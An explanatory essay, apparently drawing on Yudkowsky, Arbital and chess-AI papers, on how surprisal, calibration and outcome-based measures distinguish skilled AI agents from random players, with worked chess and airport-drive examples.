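# Do surprising moves by an AI agent show intelligence or randomness?

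## Unpredictable, random and skilled: the terms and the arithmetic

An AI agent is a program that picks actions to bring about some result. A chess program picks moves to win the game, and a share-trading program places orders to make a profit. People who watch such agents regularly fail to guess the next action. That failure doesn't by itself show that the agent is intelligent and has found something they missed, because people do just as badly at guessing the moves of a program that picks them at random.

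Suppose an amateur chess player plays a long series of games against two opponents and cannot guess the next move of either. One opponent beats her every time. The other picks its legal moves at random and loses to her every time. She would bet a good deal of money on the result of the next game against either of them. Explaining how she can confidently predict the results but not the moves takes some terms from probability theory and a little arithmetic with logarithms.

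### Surprise and the observer

A move is surprising only to an observer who expected something else. The observer's expectations form a forecast, which assigns a probability to each move the agent might make next, with the probabilities adding up to 1. An observer who knows only the rules of chess has no reason to favour any legal move, so in a position with 37 of them she gives each a probability of 1/37, or 2.7 per cent.

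The usual measure of how much an event surprised her is its surprisal, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave it:

surprisal = −log₂(p)

The unit of surprise is the bit. A fair coin landing heads yields 1 bit, and ten heads in a row, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance, yields 10 bits. The formula uses a logarithm so that the surprises of independent events add up. The probability that two independent events both happen is the product of their probabilities, and *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing* explains that minus the logarithm is the only non-negative function that grows as events get rarer and turns that product into a sum.

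For the observer who considers 37 moves equally likely, each move has a surprisal of log₂(37), about 5.2 bits, slightly more than five heads in a row from a fair coin. Entropy is the average surprisal she should expect from her own forecast, with each move's surprisal weighted by its probability. Since every move here has the same surprisal, the entropy is also about 5.2 bits, the highest possible for a forecast over 37 moves.

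How surprising a move is depends on the observer. A club player watching beside the beginner sees an obvious recapture. He gives it a probability of 1/2 and splits the other half evenly among the remaining 36 moves, which get 1/72 each. His entropy is about 3.6 bits. If the agent recaptures, his surprise is 1 bit and the beginner's is 5.2 bits. If the agent plays anything else, his surprise is 6.2 bits and hers is still 5.2. Because he knows more, he is less surprised on average but more surprised by the occasional exception.

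### A forecast can be honest and useless

Anyone can write down probabilities, so they need to be checked, and the standard check is calibration. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, events he gives a 30 per cent probability happen 30 per cent of the time in the long run. In chess, if the observer is well calibrated, the opponent plays about one in ten of the moves the observer labels "10 per cent".

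The beginner passes this check perfectly because she gave each of the 37 moves a 1 in 37 chance, and the opponent will play exactly one of them. She would pass against a world champion or a random player, even without looking at the board.

Weather forecasters have the same problem. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 rounds of forecasting in which the state of the atmosphere changed every time. An ideal forecaster observed the state and issued the best possible forecast. A "climatological" forecaster ignored it and issued the same broad long-run distribution in every round. The usual check, a histogram that shows whether the outcomes fall evenly across the range of the forecasts, was essentially flat for both, and for two other forecasters whose forecasts had built-in distortions. Gneiting and his co-authors therefore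 also judge forecasts by sharpness, which is how tightly a forecast concentrates its probability. Their rule is "the sharper the better, subject to calibration". The beginner's forecast is the least sharp possible. If the club player's forecast is also calibrated, he knows something about the opponent that she does not.

### Ignorance and dice

High entropy in the observer's forecast may come from her ignorance or from real randomness in the agent's choices, and the two are easy to confuse.

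An engine is a program that plays or evaluates a board game, and a deterministic engine returns the same move whenever it gets the same position under the same settings. It contains no randomness, yet people still cannot predict its moves. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, points out that the developers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, and of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games, did not know which moves their system would make. They could predict only that it would try to win. He adds that this unpredictability does not rule out forecasts that do better than chance. With a deterministic engine, all of the uncertainty lies in the people watching, and any of them could remove it by running a second copy.

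A second copy of the random player doesn't help anyone predict the first one's moves. The player's rule is short and everyone may know it, but in a position with 37 possible moves, no forecast made before the move can get below 5.2 bits on average, however long the forecaster studies.

Some skilled players also randomise, as good poker players do when they bluff. They follow a mixed strategy, which means choosing between moves at random with set probabilities. An opponent who knows the whole strategy still cannot tell which move will come next. Unlike the random player, these players chose their probabilities to get a better result.

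An observer who could replay one position a thousand times would soon be able to tell these players apart. The engine would repeat the same move, the random player would spread its choices evenly over all 37 moves, and the player with a mixed strategy would keep to his set proportions. The observer would still not know which of them played well. For example, a program that always plays the first legal move in alphabetical order is deterministic but plays chess very badly.

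### Measuring success against chance

Skill needs its own measure, which starts with a success criterion, the stated standard for judging whether an outcome is good or bad for the agent. In chess, the criterion is normally winning the game. In a variant where players try to lose all their pieces, giving away the queen may be an excellent move.

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a way to measure success. He ranks all possible outcomes by the criterion and takes the share that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved. The "optimization power" in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that share. The second-best of eight equally likely outcomes has a share of 2/8, so it scores 2 bits. A result that a random player equals or beats once in 1,024 tries scores 10 bits.

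Optimisation and surprisal are both measured in bits, but surprisal depends on the probability of the specific outcome, while optimisation depends on the probability of doing at least that well. A defeat that nobody foresaw has high surprisal but zero bits of optimisation, because every possible outcome is at least as good as a defeat.

An observer also has to choose the criterion before seeing the result. Otherwise, they could flip a coin 30 times, choose "exactly this string" as the criterion, and credit the coin with 30 bits. Yudkowsky raises this problem himself and answers that a description of what the agent wants and how powerful it is must shorten the description of what happens by more than its own length. Spelling out the string takes 30 bits and saves 30, so assuming that a mind wanted it gives no net saving. "It wants to win at chess" takes a few words and, if the player is strong,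 lets an observer predict the results of many games.

Critics have found gaps in the measure. *How to measure optimisation power* asks what counts as a random try, and objects that the bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes a similar complaint about rankings, that coming second of three should earn more when second place is nearly as good as first than when it is barely better than last. A commenter there adds that finding a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so most of the problem is settling what would have happened by default. In a single game of chess, the objection about how good a solution is hardly matters, since every win counts the same. But the baseline still matters, and it has to specify the opponent too, because a random player beats another random player far more often than it beats a master.

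In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, a reader supposes that any optimiser in the area is known to achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome would then be evidence against an optimiser, even though chance alone produces something that good only once in 1,024 tries. The 10-bit figure gives only the probability of doing that well by chance, which must be compared with the probability of the same outcome if the agent were skilled.

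Statisticians use the same arithmetic for experiments. *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science* counts ten heads in ten tosses as 10 bits of evidence against a coin that is fair or biased towards tails. *P-value, compatibility, and S-value* cautions that the bits count against the whole model, including its background assumptions. A chess win worth 10 bits is therefore evidence against the combined assumption that the player moved at random and the opponent was trying to win. The moves may not have been random, or the opponent may have lost on purpose.

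### The odds calculation

Suppose an observer watches an unknown player who is either strong or random. The numbers in this example are invented to show the steps. She thinks the two equally likely, so the odds of strong to random start at 1:1. In a position with 37 legal moves, the player makes a move that she thought a strong player had only a 1 per cent chance of making. A random player had a 1/37 chance of making it. The player later wins, which she thinks a strong player had a 99 per cent chance of doing and a random player 0.1 per cent. After the move, and again after the win, she multiplies the odds by the strong player's probability divided by the random player's.

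| Evidence | Probability if strong | Probability if random | Ratio | Odds, strong to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1:1 |
| The surprising move | 1% | 2.7% (1/37) | 0.37 | 0.37:1 |
| The win | 99% | 0.1% | 990 | about 366:1 |

The surprising move alone lowers the probability that the player is strong from 50 to 27 per cent, because a random player makes each silly-looking move more than twice as often as the observer expects a strong player to make this one. After the win, a strong player is the more likely explanation. If the player had made the same move, with the same surprisal, but not won, the final odds would have been 270:1 that it was random.

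The move's surprisal is 6.6 bits if the player is skilled and 5.2 bits if it plays at random, so the move shifts the odds 1.4 bits towards random play. The win shifts them just under 10 bits towards skill. Yudkowsky's measure also gives about 10 bits for this win, but the two figures are close only because a strong player is almost certain to win.

The final odds of 366:1 depend heavily on the starting odds. On a website with a thousand random players for every strong one, the same evidence leaves the odds at about 0.37:1, so the player is still more likely to be random. The result also depends on the opponent. If the opponent were so weak that a random player won one game in three, the 366:1 would fall to roughly 1.1:1. The two winning chances also have to be the chances *after* this particular move, so if the move gave away the queen for nothing, 99 per cent is too high even for a strong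 player.

The 1 per cent is the least reliable figure, because it depends on the observer's skill at chess as much as the player's. A better judge might have seen some point in the move and given it 10 per cent, and the move alone would then have favoured a strong player by 3.7 to 1. The observer will count a move as evidence of randomness if she thinks the probability of a strong player making it is below 1/37.

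Over a long game, this could lead an observer to mistake every deep player for a random one. Ten moves that she gave a 1 per cent chance each, in positions with 37 legal moves, would shift the odds 14 bits towards random and outweigh the win. But if her forecast for strong players is calibrated, a strong player makes such moves only about one time in a hundred, and the ordinary moves in between more than make up for them. On average, each move by a strong player then shifts the odds towards "strong" by 5.2 bits minus the entropy of the forecast. For forecasts like the club player's, that is 1.6 bits a move, so seven moves typically shift the odds more than the win did. For the beginner's uniform forecast it is exactly zero, so she could watch moves for ever without learning whether the player was strong or random. A long run of 1 per cent moves followed by a win should make an observer doubt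 her forecast.

The calculation also includes only two kinds of player. If the alternative to a strong player is a middling one who wins half of such games, the win favours "strong" by only 2 to 1. If the player could also be a machine that draws its moves at random from the observer's own forecast of a strong player's moves, every move has the same probability for the machine as for a strong player, and only the results can distinguish them.

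## A player that copies a forecast of Kasparov's moves

In 2008, Yudkowsky published a thought experiment about a machine that draws its chess moves from an observer's forecast of a strong player. Yudkowsky, who said he played about two games of chess a year, imagined sitting in a box, receiving chess positions, and writing down the probability that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, would make each legal move.

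His guesses would be weak but not worthless. He would expect Kasparov to open with the king's pawn more often than with the pawn in front of the king's knight. He would be sure that Kasparov wouldn't allow a checkmate on the next move, and fairly sure that Kasparov wouldn't leave his queen where an opponent could take it. Yudkowsky then imagined that these forecasts were calibrated and that a computer played chess by drawing each move at random with the probabilities he had written down.

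On every turn, his forecast of this imitator's next move is identical to his forecast of Kasparov's, but he would easily beat the imitator and lose badly to Kasparov. He would groan if Kasparov made a move he had thought very unlikely, because Kasparov had probably seen something he hadn't. If the imitator made the same move, he would expect a quick win. Yampolskiy opens his paper on unpredictability with Yudkowsky's conclusion that an intelligent player is hard to predict in a different way from random noise.

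The imitator is an even weaker player than Yudkowsky. It gets all its chess knowledge from him, but it plays the move he thinks is best only as often as he expects Kasparov to play it, whereas Yudkowsky would play that move every time.

### Same forecast, different result

In theory, this shouldn't be possible. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it. If two opponents have the same move probabilities on every turn, and the observer replies to both in the same way, every possible game is equally likely against either opponent, so her chance of winning should be the same too.

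An observer with unlimited computing power would have to accept that and change one of her forecasts. A real observer never does the multiplication, because with 37 legal moves in each position and 40 moves by each side, there are about 10¹²⁵ possible games. She assigns move probabilities one position at a time, but she bases her belief that Kasparov will win on his record against other strong players.

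*Vingean uncertainty* retells the story with Deep Blue in place of Kasparov and calls the imitator RandomBlue. The article is from Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, and its title is Arbital's term for being less sure of a smarter agent's actions and surer of the outcome. According to the article, the observer's probabilities for the moves don't fully capture her beliefs about their consequences. If she is a beginner who gives every legal move the same probability, RandomBlue plays at random, even though she gives the same probabilities for the real Deep Blue's moves.

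Deep Blue plays the move that its search of possible continuations rated highest. When it plays a move the observer thought unlikely, she learns that it rated this move above her own favourite. The most likely explanation is that the move is much better than it looked to her. When RandomBlue plays such a move, she learns nothing about the position, so she has no reason to change her low opinion of the move.

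### A queen sacrifice that works one time in fifty

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose an ordinary move, A, wins 60 per cent of the time, and the only alternative is a queen sacrifice, B. In 2 per cent of positions that look like this one, B wins 90 per cent of the time. In the other 98 per cent, it wins only 10 per cent of the time. Kasparov can calculate which kind of position he has, but the observer can't.

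Kasparov plays B only when it works, so the observer correctly gives it a probability of 2 per cent. If she then sees him play it, she knows that it works, and his winning chance rises to 90 per cent. The imitator also plays B 2 per cent of the time, but without any knowledge of whether it works. Its winning chance after the sacrifice is

0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 10% = 11.6%

In this one position, before anyone has moved, Kasparov has a 60.6 per cent chance of winning and the imitator has a 59.0 per cent chance. The weak player whose forecast the imitator copies can't tell the two kinds of position apart, so she always plays A. That gives her a 60.0 per cent chance, slightly better than the imitator's.

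Those differences are small, but they recur on every move. Suppose her forecast of Kasparov's moves typically puts a total of 5 per cent on moves that would lose the game. An imitator that draws 40 moves from such forecasts has only a 13 per cent chance of avoiding every losing move.

Real sacrifices can depend on details this small. In *Oracle*, an article about a program that predicts human moves, the chess master Yosha Iglesias describes a 2024 game in which Salem gave up a rook and then his queen to force checkmate against Fedoseev. If one pawn had stood on c6 instead of c5, the rook sacrifice would have been a mistake. Iglesias argues that nobody could know by intuition whether the sacrifice worked, because the position matched no familiar pattern and had to be calculated.

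The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that Kasparov never misjudges the sacrifice, because good sacrifices are so rare here that even a small error rate would make bad ones a substantial share of the total. If he also played B by mistake in 1 per cent of the positions where it fails, about a third of his sacrifices would be errors, and his chance of winning after a sacrifice would be 64 per cent instead of 90. If he made this mistake more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, he would be less likely to win after the sacrifice than after the ordinary move.

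A surprising move can also be a sign that a player who makes no mistakes is in trouble. Suppose that in another 2 per cent of these positions A has a hidden flaw and wins only 5 per cent of the time. Kasparov would then choose B, the unsound sacrifice, which wins 10 per cent of the time. An observer who sees him play B can't tell whether Kasparov has found a brilliant attack or is desperate, and should lower the estimate of Kasparov's chance of winning from about 60 per cent to 50. Arbital allows that the expected move may have been worse than it looked, but holds that an unexpectedly good move is usually the better explanation. I wouldn't rely on that generalization in positions where a player is already in trouble.

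### What readers objected to

Yudkowsky wrote that the imitator would sometimes make dreadful moves that Kasparov would never make, such as opening with the pawn in front of the king's knight. A reader pointed out that if Yudkowsky believed Kasparov would *never* play this, he should have given it a probability of zero, and the imitator would never play it either. The reader is right about the wording, and replacing "never" with "rarely" in both places would fix it.

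The argument still holds because the observer doesn't need to know which moves Kasparov would never make. Suppose she gives a 1 per cent probability to each of ten odd-looking moves. She may be confident that at least nine are terrible and that Kasparov would never play them. But she can't tell which nine, so she has to leave some probability on all ten, and the imitator will sometimes play each of them.

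The forecast can be calibrated even if chance alone produced the bad moves, because calibration only requires the right frequency. In 1,000 positions like the one above, Kasparov and the imitator each sacrifice the queen about 20 times, so a forecast of 2 per cent is equally accurate for both. Kasparov's sacrifices all work, but the imitator chooses its positions at random, so on average fewer than one of its sacrifices works.

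Someone else asked whether Kasparov would beat a machine that drew its moves from probabilities he had written down for his own play. Other readers disagreed about this, and the answer depends on when he writes the probabilities down. If he analyses each position as carefully as in a real game, he will put nearly all the probability on the move he would choose, and the machine will play about as well as he does. If he gives a quick estimate before calculating, he might put 2 per cent on the queen sacrifice, and the machine would be back to 59.0 per cent in that position. The reader who asked also noted that a player who had solved chess would put 100 per cent on a correct move every time, so copying those probabilities would lose nothing.

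The imitator picks each move by a separate random draw from the forecast, so it can't reliably follow a plan. Most chess engines play very well without carrying a plan from move to move, but an engine that finds a winning attack will normally find it again on its next turn, because it repeats the calculation. If the sacrifice needs three exact follow-up moves, and the observer gives each of them a 30 per cent chance, the imitator will play all three less than 3 per cent of the time. The 11.6 per cent above overstates how well the imitator would do, because it assumes that a competent player takes over after the sacrifice.

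### Programs that forecast human moves

Nobody has run this experiment with Yudkowsky as the forecaster, but researchers have built programs that do roughly the same job. Each is a policy network, a neural network that learns from records of human games to give a probability for every possible move. The usual test is move-matching accuracy, which is how often the move with the highest probability is the one the human played.

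The early landmark in predicting human chess moves is Maia, a family of nine networks described in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020). Each network learned from 12 million games on the website Lichess between players in one rating band, and the bands ran from 1100 to 1900. Ratings are computed from players' results, and the Lichess average was about 1525. The networks matched 46 to 53 per cent of human moves, and each did best on players close to the level it had learned from. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, matched 33 to 41 per cent, and the engine Leela matched 46 per cent at best. Limiting how far Stockfish looked ahead weakened its play but generally didn't improve its predictions of weak players' moves.

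Later programs have improved on this gradually. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with one that adjusts its forecast to the skill of both players. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, trained on Lichess games up to July 2025, and compared it with earlier programs on the same 884,049 positions from fast games. Maia matched 51.6 per cent of the moves, Maia-2 52.0 per cent and Maia-3 57.1 per cent. GPT-3.5, a general language model not designed for chess, matched 53.7 per cent.

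The best of these forecasters still predicts the wrong move more than 40 per cent of the time. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because two players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. Accuracy also counts only the most likely move, so it doesn't show whether moves given a 2 per cent chance are played 2 per cent of the time. An imitator's strength depends on those moves too.

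### Drawing from the forecast against real opponents

To turn such a network into a player, someone has to set its temperature, which controls how it picks a move from its probabilities. At temperature 1, it plays each move with the probability it forecast for that move, as RandomBlue does. Near zero, it almost always plays the most likely move.

The usual formula for a temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With the forecast of 98 per cent for A and 2 per cent for B, the imitator plays B, the sacrifice, in about one game in 2,400 at a temperature of 0.5, and in one game in 8 at a temperature of 2. Its chance of winning from that position is 60.0 per cent near temperature zero, 59.0 per cent at 1 and 54 per cent at 2.

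Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing the imitator in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. They trained a network called Allie on 91 million Lichess games and had several versions of it, along with Maia, play 7,483 fast games against 2,412 people. The table gives each Allie version's performance rating against weak and very strong opponents.

| How Allie chose its moves | Against players rated about 1100 | Against players rated about 2500 |
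|---|---|---|
| Drew from its forecast of a player at the opponent's level | 1134 | 2136 |
| Took the likeliest move of a 2500-rated player | 1799 | 2260 |
| Added a fixed amount of search | 1180 | 2318 |
| Added search, with more of it where a human would think longer | 1196 | 2528 |

A program that sampled its moves from a forecast of what 1100-rated players would do played at about 1100 itself. When the forecast was for 2500-rated players, the program played more than 350 points below their level and scored only 11 per cent against opponents rated above 2400. Always choosing the most likely move instead closed about a third of the gap.

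The thought experiment suggests why the imitation worked for weak players and failed for very strong ones. Weak players make bad moves fairly often, so a network that makes them at the same rate is a fair copy. Very strong players make far fewer, and much of the spread in a forecast of their moves comes from the network's inability to find the moves they find. Sampling a move from that forecast can therefore produce blunders that such players would rarely make. This is an interpretation, since the experiment didn't separate the spread caused by the network's limitations from the variation in the players' own moves, but it fits the players' comments, particularly their complaints about blunders late in the game.

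Adding search made the program much stronger. The most successful version examined 50 possible continuations per move on average, and judged them using only what the network had learned from human games. Against the strongest opponents, it performed about 390 points better than the version that drew its moves from the forecast. Yet it matched human moves 55.9 per cent of the time, against 55.7 per cent without search, so two programs can forecast human moves almost equally well and still differ greatly in strength. These accuracy figures are averages over players of all levels, though, and the version with search did forecast better for players rated 2300 and above.

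For Maia, which predicted much weaker players, adding search had made the forecasts worse by 5 to 10 percentage points. Iglesias reports the same weakness in GPT-3.5, which she used as a source of intuitive guesses. She found that its errors were systematic because it couldn't calculate, so she corrected its probabilities with Stockfish. By her own figures, which haven't been peer-reviewed, the corrected forecasts matched 56 to 63 per cent of moves, depending on the players and the time limit.

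### When the copy beats the players it copied

Allie's most likely moves were still weaker than the play of the strongest humans in its data. A different team, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), asked in *Transcendence* whether a network could outplay everyone it had learned from. They trained separate networks on Lichess games played from January to October 2023 by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks received each game only as a string of text, with no picture of the board and no statement of the rules. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish at three of its weaker levels, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

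At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. The first network was therefore rated roughly 500 points above the best players in its training data. Neither network outperformed the players it was trained on when it sampled moves directly from its forecast.

A short proof shows that a network can't outperform the best player in its training data by drawing moves at random from its forecast. A perfectly trained network's forecast is the average of the forecasts for all the individual players. If the network draws its moves from that average, its expected result in each position is the average of the players' expected results, which can't be higher than the best player's. The proof assumes that all the players face the same mix of positions and contribute equally to the data.

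Choosing the most likely move works more like a vote. Suppose 40 per cent of players find the best move and the other 60 per cent split evenly between six different mistakes. A network that samples from a forecast of these players' moves plays the best move 40 per cent of the time. A network with its temperature near zero, which chooses the most likely move, plays the best move every time because each mistake gets only 10 per cent. But if all 60 per cent make the same mistake, this second network makes it every time, while sampling would still find the best move 40 per cent of the time.

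The researchers looked at 100 games that the network limited to 1000 played near temperature zero against Stockfish's lowest level. In each position, they compared the moves the network would have made at different temperatures and judged them using a stronger Stockfish analysis.

| Temperature | Average winning chance after the move | How often it chose the best move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% |
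| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% |
| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% |

Lowering the temperature gained only about 2 percentage points on average. It hardly mattered in most positions but made a large difference in a few, as one would expect if its main benefit is avoiding occasional blunders.

The network limited to 1500 didn't beat its sources at any temperature. Zhang, Zhu and their co-authors suggest that this is because its training data were less varied. Random mistakes may explain the gap between a 1000-rated player and a 1500-rated one, but they don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. The researchers did find less variety in the higher-rated group's moves, though they could measure it only in positions that came up more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. I don't think this settles the question, because the two successful networks both ended up near 1500. Networks of this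 size, playing without a board, may not be able to get much further whatever games they learn from.

A follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested the voting explanation in a world of fictional facts, where the researchers could control the mistakes. They simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who each got only 20 per cent of the facts right, and whose errors were independent, a language model trained on their writing answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the individual experts. Voting doesn't remove misconceptions that the experts share. To overcome those, the model needed training data in which experts wrote more about the subjects they knew. These results support the explanation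 in general, but they don't show that it explains why the chess network failed.

Yudkowsky's forecast consisted of one weak player's guesses about a champion, so it contained no chess knowledge that he lacked, and a player that copied it couldn't beat him. The networks, by contrast, learned from the recorded moves of huge numbers of people. These people make different mistakes, which can cancel out, so a network can play better than the people it copies.

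But the vote improves play by discarding unusual moves, including good ones. In the queen-sacrifice example, a network near temperature zero would play A every time and win 60.0 per cent of its games, missing the sacrifice that takes Kasparov to 60.6. Zhang, Zhu and their co-authors likewise say their result is evidence that a model can remove human errors, but not that it can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

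## Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky assigned the same probabilities to Kasparov's moves and the imitator's, yet he would have bet on Kasparov and against the imitator. So his confidence about the result must come from something other than his forecast of the moves. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he explains this kind of confidence using the example of a drive to the airport.

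A visitor to an unfamiliar city gets a lift to the airport from a local friend. At each junction she can't tell whether he will turn left, turn right or drive straight on, but she is sure they will get there. If the trip passes 15 junctions with three exits each, there are about 14 million possible sequences of turns. She would be just as confident of arriving if he lived on the other side of the city and had to take a completely different route.

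The visitor's method predicts only where the trip ends, and it doesn't need the starting point. Forecasts of physical systems don't usually work this way. An astronomer has to know where the planets are now to predict where they will be next year. Some processes can be predicted without working through every step. If a coin starts heads up and someone turns it over once a minute, it will show heads after 100 minutes. But the same reasoning also gives the coin's position at minute 37, and it requires knowing that the coin started heads up.

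A passenger's prediction that her driver will get her to the airport in time relies on three things: he wants her to catch the flight, he can plan a route, and he knows the city well enough to follow one. She doesn't have to know the city herself. If any of the three is false, the prediction can fail. A friend who secretly wants her to stay another week may miss the turn-off on purpose, and an excellent planner with a wrong map may end up at a river with no bridge.

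Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a match between Kasparov and an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, so in any position he would assign the same probabilities to either player's next move. He believes Kasparov is better, but this affects only his forecast of the result, which puts most of the probability on final positions that Kasparov has won. The forecast is vague because there are vast numbers of such positions, but a draw or a loss for Kasparov would still count against it.

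### Vinge's principle

The novelist Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out what a much cleverer character would do.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the general claim that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. If an amateur could always predict Deep Blue's moves, she could make those moves in her own games and play at least as well as Deep Blue. She doesn't play that well, so she can't always predict its moves.

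A reader of the article objected that anyone could work through Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper, given an absurd amount of time, and so predict every move. Arbital allows for this by limiting its claim to prediction "without machine aid". An amateur with a second copy of the program could predict every move, but she could also use that copy to play as well as Deep Blue. The argument works as long as she has the same time and help for playing as for predicting.

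However, it rules out much less than it seems to, because someone can be very good at predicting Deep Blue's moves and still be a much weaker player. If she predicts each move with 90 per cent accuracy and her errors are independent, she will get all 40 moves of a game right less than 2 per cent of the time, and the moves she misses may be the ones that decide the game.

The argument also doesn't work in reverse, because an agent can surprise people without being smarter than they are. A random player can do this. Yampolskiy quotes another Arbital article, which says that a program can too if it searches options people handle badly, even when it is less competent than they are overall.

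Yampolskiy also argues for the principle with a proof by contradiction. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, she could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. The proof assumes that making the same decisions makes her equally smart, which is plausible only if she can predict all of them. If she fails to predict even one important decision, there is no contradiction. Yampolskiy's definition of unpredictability is consistent with this limit, since it rules out only people predicting such a system "precisely and consistently".

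He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the observer and the agent. This is harder to defend. A random player is far less intelligent than the person watching it, yet over a long run of moves it surprises her as much as any player can. And when a queen can be captured for free, the world champion's move is no harder to guess than a club player's.

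### Simple games and recognisable moves

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses noughts and crosses as an example of a task that people can already do as well as possible. Most children learn how to force a draw, so no machine can play it better than they do. An observer may still not know whether a perfect player will start in the centre or in a corner, because both lead to a draw.

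The principle also concerns *finding* a good move, which is often harder than recognising one. Most people need several minutes to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but a few seconds to check that 83 × 97 works.

In chess, the difference between recognising the best move and finding it is smaller than it looks. If an amateur could reliably recognise the best move when shown it, she could find it by checking all 37 legal moves in a position. She can often recognise a whole line of play that ends in checkmate, but with 37 choices at every step, there are about 69 million lines of five moves, far too many for her to check. Once a champion has played one of them out, though, she can see that it worked, and a move she first took for a blunder starts to make sense.

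Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's description of an agent that uses facts people don't know, so they couldn't recognise its plan as a winning one even if they saw it in advance. An observer could judge such an agent only by its results.

### Elo ratings

Chess and Go players make forecasts from results all the time, using Elo ratings. The formula gives a player's expected score against an opponent, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0:

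expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Here D is the player's rating minus the opponent's.

| Rating advantage | Expected score | Odds if there are no draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1:1 |
| 200 | 0.76 | about 3:1 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 10:1 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 100:1 |

An expected score of 0.76 could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in 100 games, or 52 wins and 48 draws. After each game, the player's rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected scores. With a constant of 20, a player expected to score 0.76 gains 4.8 points for a win and drops 15.2 for a loss. If the forecast is right, the rating changes cancel out on average.

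Chess ratings don't take the moves into account. A player who wins by wild sacrifices can have the same rating as one who wins by slow manoeuvring, and someone who has never seen a chessboard can use that rating to forecast both players' results.

Other measures do take the moves into account. *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* (Ismail, 2022) proposes a score that combines a player's results with the size of the mistakes that a chess engine finds in the player's moves. Bobby Fischer and Magnus Carlsen both averaged 157 in top-level games, on a scale where an average person scores 100. Fischer lost more through mistakes, an average of 0.75 of a game against Carlsen's 0.66. Ismail suggests that Fischer's moves provoked more errors from his opponents.

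Elo ratings assume that a single number can describe a player's strength. If Anna is a 10 to 1 favourite against Ben, and Ben is a 10 to 1 favourite against Carla, the formula makes Anna a 100 to 1 favourite against Carla, even if the two have never played each other.

### Random players and pinballs

A random player's defeats are as predictable as a champion's wins. If the amateur gives each a 99 per cent chance, her two forecasts have the same entropy, 0.08 bits. It may therefore seem that predictable results can't be a sign of skill.

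Against a good opponent, random play would almost never produce the champion's wins but would nearly always produce the random player's losses. A string of losses can still be a sign of skill if the goal is to lose. Two random players who take turns moving first will each lose at most half of their games on average, so a player who loses nearly every game against a random opponent is probably trying to lose.

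A different difficulty is that an object with no intelligence can also take an unpredictable path to a predictable outcome. A pinball bounces so chaotically that, according to AI Impacts, no intelligence could plan a shot more than a few bounces ahead. Yet everyone knows that the ball will end up at the bottom.

Changing the obstacles is one way to tell the ball from the driver. If someone fixes a bar across the drain, the ball stops against it, but if the police close the main road, the driver turns round, heads away from the airport for a mile and takes another route.

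The other way is to ask whether the probabilities of the individual steps already explain the result. On a board with 12 rows of pegs, the ball goes left or right at each peg with equal probability and always drops to the next row. All 4,096 paths end at the bottom, so an observer who knows the rule for each step can predict that result without knowing anything about goals. In the driver's case, the visitor gives each of the three exits at a junction a probability of one third. If only one route would get them to the airport in time and it takes ten correct choices, those probabilities give her one chance in 59,049 of catching the flight. She is still confident because she knows that he is choosing the turns to get there.

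Even a thermostat passes the first test. If someone opens a window, it runs the heating for longer and brings the room back to 20 degrees. Nobody can predict a day ahead when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. But the thermostat can handle only one kind of obstacle, and anyone who can read the thermometer can predict what it will do next. The driver can deal with closed roads, traffic jams and a flat tyre. The wider the range of obstacles an agent can overcome, the better the case for calling it intelligent.

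### The odd player that beat KataGo

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Each tries to surround more territory than the other and can capture the other's groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, combines a neural network with search and learned mostly by playing against itself. By 2022, anyone who knew its results would have expected it to easily beat an opponent that amateurs could defeat.

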